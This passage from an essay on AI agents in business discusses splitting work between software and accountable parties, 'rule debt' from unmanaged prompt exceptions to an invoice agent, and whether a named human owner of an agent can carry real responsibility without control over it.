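| Scoring suppliers' risk, then approving one | Moderate for the score, high for the approval | For the score, but not for the approval | Buy the score, keep the approval |

Hydari and Muzaffar cite Walmart's automated negotiations with suppliers as an example of splitting. The software negotiates within limits that Walmart sets, and Walmart also decides when a person should step in and what needs approval. The pump manufacturer could similarly buy draft answers to support questions but have its own engineers approve any that concern hazardous liquids.

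When work stays with the accountable party, that party can be an outside firm rather than the deployer's own staff. A company buys its audit from an outside firm, which examines the evidence, signs the opinion and answers for it. The same may be true of the legal work that companies still send to law firms, which take professional responsibility for their advice.

The example of the poor supplier suggests that a contract alone doesn't show whether a supplier can take on responsibility for harm. A supplier with $2 million may sign a warranty for $10 million of harm, but it can cover at most a fifth of the loss. The manufacturer should probably treat the rest as its own responsibility when it decides whether to buy.

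Hydari and Muzaffar expect a company to build up "rule debt" if it hands AI agents work that it still has to answer for. Rule debt arises when a company's rules move out of its official systems and into prompts that nobody manages. The name comes from technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts in code that someone has to fix later.

For example, the manufacturer's policy is to query any price more than two percent above the order. A clerk tells the invoice agent to let small freight charges through for one steel supplier. Another adds an exception for urgent castings. A year later the agent has 60 such instructions, some of which contradict each other or the policy. Nobody has tested them together or knows who wrote them, and when an auditor asks why the agent paid a certain invoice, the accounts department can't explain. The department could have avoided this by giving each instruction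 an owner, a dated history and a test, and by checking it against the policy.

Hydari and Muzaffar expect rule debt to grow fastest when companies buy work without keeping control of its rules. Rule debt could easily build up around an integrated agent too, because the clerks who direct it every day have the most opportunities to add exceptions. The agent's memory may also hold rules that it inferred from their corrections and that nobody wrote down.

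The theory is plausible but untested. Hydari and Muzaffar present their cases as illustrations, not evidence, and leave others to test their seven propositions. Researchers would need to measure verification cost and responsibility before seeing what companies did, because almost any outcome could fit the theory if they were free to divide a job into smaller pieces afterwards. One prediction that could be checked is that, as certification and insurance improve, companies will outsource a task before they transfer responsibility for it. The theory also predicts that after a serious failure, companies will take back review and approval before the task itself.

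### A named owner without control

Accountability rules often make a named person responsible for an agent. A company might list its accounts supervisor as the owner of its invoice agent, partly because people who feel less responsible may check less carefully. But the person named may not be able to prevent the harm. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* warns that giving users a right to explanations could lead courts to presume that users control the system and to hold them liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. *How to Count AIs* notes that people can't perfectly monitor or control their agents, so holding them liable may seem "unfair, performative, and ineffective".

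An accounts supervisor might oversee an agent that prepares about 150 payments a day. Checking them all at three minutes each would take seven and a half hours, and the supervisor has other work. The vendor can also update the model overnight without telling anyone in accounts. If a payment goes wrong and the company disciplines the supervisor, neither the vendor nor the managers who set the workload will have a reason to change anything.

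This is a good objection when a company only names someone, but it is weaker if the company also gives that person the power to do the job. The supervisor would need to be able to halt the agent, see its full log and postpone an update until staff have tested it, and would need enough time to review the riskiest payments. With a packaged agent or an outcome service, the manufacturer can provide some of this only if its contract with the vendor allows it. If the vendor refuses, the manufacturer can still ask the supervisor to report problems, but it shouldn't hold the supervisor responsible for preventing them.

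The company's liability to outsiders should not depend on whether the supervisor was at fault. When a delivery driver injures a cyclist, the cyclist doesn't have to show that the driver's manager could have prevented the accident. A similar rule for AI agents would let the foundry recover its money from the manufacturer, which could then work out with its vendor and its own staff what went wrong.
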